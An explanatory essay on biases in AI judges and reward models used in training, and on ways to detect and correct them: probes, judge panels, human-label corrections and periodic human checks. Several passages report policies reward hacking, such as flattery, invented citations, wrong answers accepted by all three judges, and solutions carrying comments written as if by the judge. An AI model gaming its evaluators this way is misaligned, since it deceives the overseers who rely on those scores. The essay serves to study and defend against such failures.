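Some reward models already have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer more than twice as long. The oldest model was much more likely to choose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long.

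Fein and colleagues then tried to remove biases without retraining. Before it calculates a score, a reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged these lists over long answers and over short ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. With that direction scaled to a length of one and called $p$, the correction removes the part of $h$ that lies along it:

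$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

They tested the length correction by having each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to a mathematics problem. As intended, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length, from 0.076 to 0.007, but it barely changed the accuracy of the chosen answers, which rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On a general benchmark, the reward models' average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

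The same method reduced the reward models' bias against answers that express uncertainty, but it failed to correct their tendency to agree with users. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured that answer 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. The method couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. The reward models also slightly favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models, a bias that Fein and colleagues consider too complex for this kind of correction.

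A correction that helps one reward model can harm another. One test measured whether the reward models preferred confident statements when the answer was correct. Full correction raised the relevant correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model and lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, so developers need to repeat the audit whenever they replace the judge.

A policy can also exploit a judge's remaining errors after one is corrected. Suppose flattery earns 1.4 extra points, markdown 0.8 and invented citations 0.5, and the policy can use all three at once. Removing the bonus for flattery lowers the unearned reward from 2.7 points to 1.3, but training will still push the policy towards markdown and invented citations. Fein and colleagues didn't examine what a policy would learn from a corrected reward model during reinforcement learning, and choosing among 64 answers puts far less pressure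 on a judge than a full training run.

An audit also finds biases only in the kinds of answers it examines, and a policy in training may produce new kinds. This limit applies even to automated searches like the one by Wedgwood and colleagues, which can find biases nobody had suspected. Knowing how a judge is being misled doesn't guarantee a fix either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, gpt-oss-120b continued to reward the misleading text after the researchers had warned it.

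### Explanations and internal signals

Checking a judge by asking it to explain its verdicts takes less work than editing answers, but the explanations can leave out what affected the verdicts. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added labels saying when each text was written or who wrote it, and asked for a brief reason with each verdict.

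On the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950. With the dates swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. The same swap changed Gemini's rate by 16 points. Swapping labels that attributed one answer to an expert and the other to an unknown source changed GPT-4o's rate by 18 points. The judges' explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label.

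With 100 pairs, the random error on such a shift is up to about 13 points, so the largest effects are clear but some of the smaller ones could be chance. Marioriyad and colleagues also put the labels in the judge's prompt and didn't test whether a date or a claim to expertise has the same effect inside an answer. Their results still show that paired edits are a better audit than explanations, because swapping the labels exposed a bias that a developer would have missed even after reading every explanation.

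Developers can also examine a judge's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 openly available judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. Without changing the judges, the researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the human label from each judge's activations. The probes agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time.

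Much of that success may come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would score about 80% on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't claim that the judges used this information to reach their verdicts.

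The gain from probes depends on the test. Across eight benchmarks, average accuracy was 57.7% for single verdicts, 62.5% after averaging both answer orders and 72.1% for the probes. The probes helped most where length alone could predict the human labels, and hardly at all on two benchmarks where it couldn't. They also gave no advantage on two sets of answers in Indian languages that the judges scored one at a time. Each set had only 80 human scores, but judges usually score answers one at a time when they supply the reward directly, so probes may help least in that setting.

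Removing a judge's bias also doesn't necessarily improve its verdicts. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the direction that represents length from the judges' activations, the measured length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight reversal, but agreement with human labels didn't change.

They also trained small policies on different labels for the same pairs and tested how often the policies favoured the better answer. On LLMBar, a policy trained on the judge's verdicts was right 46.3% of the time, one trained on the probe's labels 78.7%, and one trained on human labels 82.5%. On a less deceptive benchmark, the differences were small. These policies learned from a fixed set of labels. If the probe scored new answers throughout a long training run, the policy could start to exploit the probe's errors too.

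A safer use of the probe may be to decide which cases need a human check. On LLMBar, the judge's own confidence was worse than chance at predicting which of its verdicts were right, while the probe's confidence was much better. Reward models seem to contain similar information, since readings from their middle layers had correlations with human labels 0.2 to 0.3 higher than their final scores did. Developers can therefore use this kind of probe with human labels too, as long as they train a reward model on them.

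### Panels of judges

Another way to reduce errors is to average several judges. Suppose each judge's error has variance $s^2$ and every pair of judges has errors with a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average error of $k$ judges is

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

With five judges and a correlation of 0.6, averaging leaves 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, or 68%, of the error variance. If the errors were independent, only 20% would remain. Adding more judges could never bring the figure below 60%. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.65 for models from different companies, which suggests that 0.6 is realistic, although noise in the human labels inflated their figure. The formula also leaves out any bias that affects all the judges by the same amount on every answer with a given feature, and averaging doesn't reduce that bias.

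Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) report larger gains from a panel in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. They gave ten judges different criteria, such as truthfulness and clarity, and used the scores to predict overall preference. The best single judge explained 35% of the variation in preferences, a simple average of all ten explained 50%, and a small network trained to combine them explained 58%. Some of the improvement must come from covering more criteria, since a judge of clarity can't be expected to catch a false claim. The preferences came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child and a professor, so they may share some of the judges' biases.

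The trained combination depends on the labels it learns from. Sprejer and colleagues corrupted some of the simulated raters and found that random noise did less damage than repeatable distortions, such as avoiding the ends of the scale. With half the raters distorted this way, the combination explained less than 40% of the variation. A panel trained on biased labels will probably reproduce some of their bias.

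*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system that chooses a different panel for each text. For each of ten AI judges, the researchers trained a program to predict whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's, using features of the text such as length, vocabulary and topic. The system averages the scores of the judges with the best predicted reliability, giving more weight to those predicted to be most reliable. It agreed with experts better than single judges or fixed panels did. In two tests, it performed best with about five to eight judges and slightly worse with more.

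This result is also worrying, because if a simple program can predict from the text when a judge will be wrong, a policy might learn to do so too. Choosing which judge to use for each text makes errors harder to exploit only if the other judges don't share them. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, three model families had to approve each answer, but the policy still produced more wrong answers that all three accepted.

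### Combining AI labels with human ones

Instead of trying to remove a judge's bias, developers can measure it with a few human labels and subtract it. Suppose an AI judge compares a new model with an old one on $N$ requests, and people compare the answers to a further $n$ requests, which the judge also labels. Let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the judge prefers the new model's answer and 0 otherwise, and let $Z$ be the human equivalent. The corrected win rate is

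$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{Z}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\hat{Z}_j - Z_j\right)$$

If the judge gives the new model a 62% win rate on 10,000 requests, and on another 500 it gives 61% while people give 54% on the same requests, the judge's rate is 7 points higher than theirs. Subtracting that difference from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to training. They calculate the policy's training loss from the AI labels, then subtract an estimate of how much the judge's mistakes have distorted it. For a policy $\pi$, with $\ell$ as the loss on one comparison, they minimise

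$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\pi, \hat{Z}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\left[\ell(\pi, \hat{Z}_j) - \ell(\pi, Z_j)\right]$$

The answers that people labelled may come from a different model than those the judge labelled, so the weight $w_j$ gives more influence to human-labelled pairs that resemble the judge-labelled ones.

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues created the "AI" labels by randomly reversing 40% of the original labels, then restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. For dialogue, the correction recovered 92% of the gap in win rate between training on the mixed labels and training on all the correct ones. But random reversals introduce noise rather than bias. In a more realistic test, a small language model supplied the AI labels and a much larger one stood in for people. The two models agreed only 62% of the time, and the correction recovered about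 60% of the gap. The larger model also did the final scoring.

The method saves more human labels when the judge agrees with people more often. In the win-rate example, if the judge disagreed with people on 30% of comparisons, the corrected estimate would be slightly noisier than one based on the 500 human labels alone. Giving the AI labels less weight avoids this, but the gain is small. If both the human and AI labels split about evenly between wins and losses, the best weight would make the estimate about as precise as one based on 600 human labels. If the judge disagreed on only 10% of comparisons, the equivalent would be about 1,300. The AI judges studied by Wedgwood and colleagues disagreed with single human labels on about 30% of pairs, though much of that was probably noise in the human labels.

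The method also needs human labels for the kinds of answers the policy produces. If the policy discovers a trick that none of the labelled answers use, the labels contain no information about how the judge responds to it, and the weights can't add any. Collecting all the labels before training therefore makes the correction weakest where the policy has changed most.

### Changing the judge and checking during training

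A developer could switch judges during training so that the policy has less time to exploit any one of them. If the developer picks one of several judges at random for each request, the policy receives their average score over time, with some noise, and can still learn any trick that raises that average. Replacing one judge with another partway through should remove only the habits that the new judge doesn't reward.

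The evidence for this is indirect. In Zhou's experiment, judges that had taken no part in training accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training than before. A replacement judge would therefore be partly fooled from the start. Brown-Cohen and Kenton kept the same judge throughout each run, so their experiments don't show whether switching judges would have delayed the decline in accuracy.

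Developers can withhold a judge from training and use it as a reference standard for detecting reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the withheld judge detected reward hacking when the small judges used in training scored answers immediately, but not when they reasoned first. A withheld judge also becomes less useful if developers repeatedly use its scores to choose which version of the policy to keep, because this selects for its errors too.

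Periodic human checks can reveal errors that AI judges share, and the number of checks needed depends on the error. A developer needs about 1,600 human comparisons at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 55% to 50%. Conspicuous tricks take far fewer checks to find. When 90% of the solutions in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiment contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic, a person who read three random solutions would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one such comment.

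Such checks have had mixed results. In AlpacaFarm, human ratings showed that further training on human labels was making the policy worse, and careful reading exposed the misleading text that AI judges had missed. But ordinary user ratings can help cause a problem instead of revealing it, as happened with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. This is less likely with ratings from people who have no stake in the answer, or with checks by experts who can verify it.

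### What human raters can add

Developers can also correct human raters, though more slowly, by training them on difficult examples, removing those who fail hidden test questions, and having an expert settle disagreements. Taking a majority vote also helps when raters make different mistakes. If three raters are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time. Voting would help less with three AI judges that have the same accuracy but correlated errors. It also won't help where human raters share a bias, such as the strong preference for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

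Human raters can also report problems that nobody asked about. In an interview, a rater might say that an answer seems written for its evaluator instead of the user, or that the guidelines reward something unhelpful. But raters can leave out what influenced them when they explain their ratings, as the AI judges did, so developers should use paired edits to test any bias a rater suggests.

Human raters may be most useful because their errors differ from those of AI judges. Cong and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the cases that were hard for people and those that were hard for AI judges. If one person's errors and one AI judge's errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.2, averaging their scores leaves 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 60% of that variance. This is less than the 68% left by the panel of five AI judges, whose errors are more strongly correlated. Human ratings are often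 noisier than an AI judge's, so it may take the average of several people to match the AI judge's variance.

That independence is easy to lose. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, annotators moved their labels towards a model's suggestions. Developers who want people to catch a judge's mistakes should therefore collect people's verdicts before showing them the judge's.
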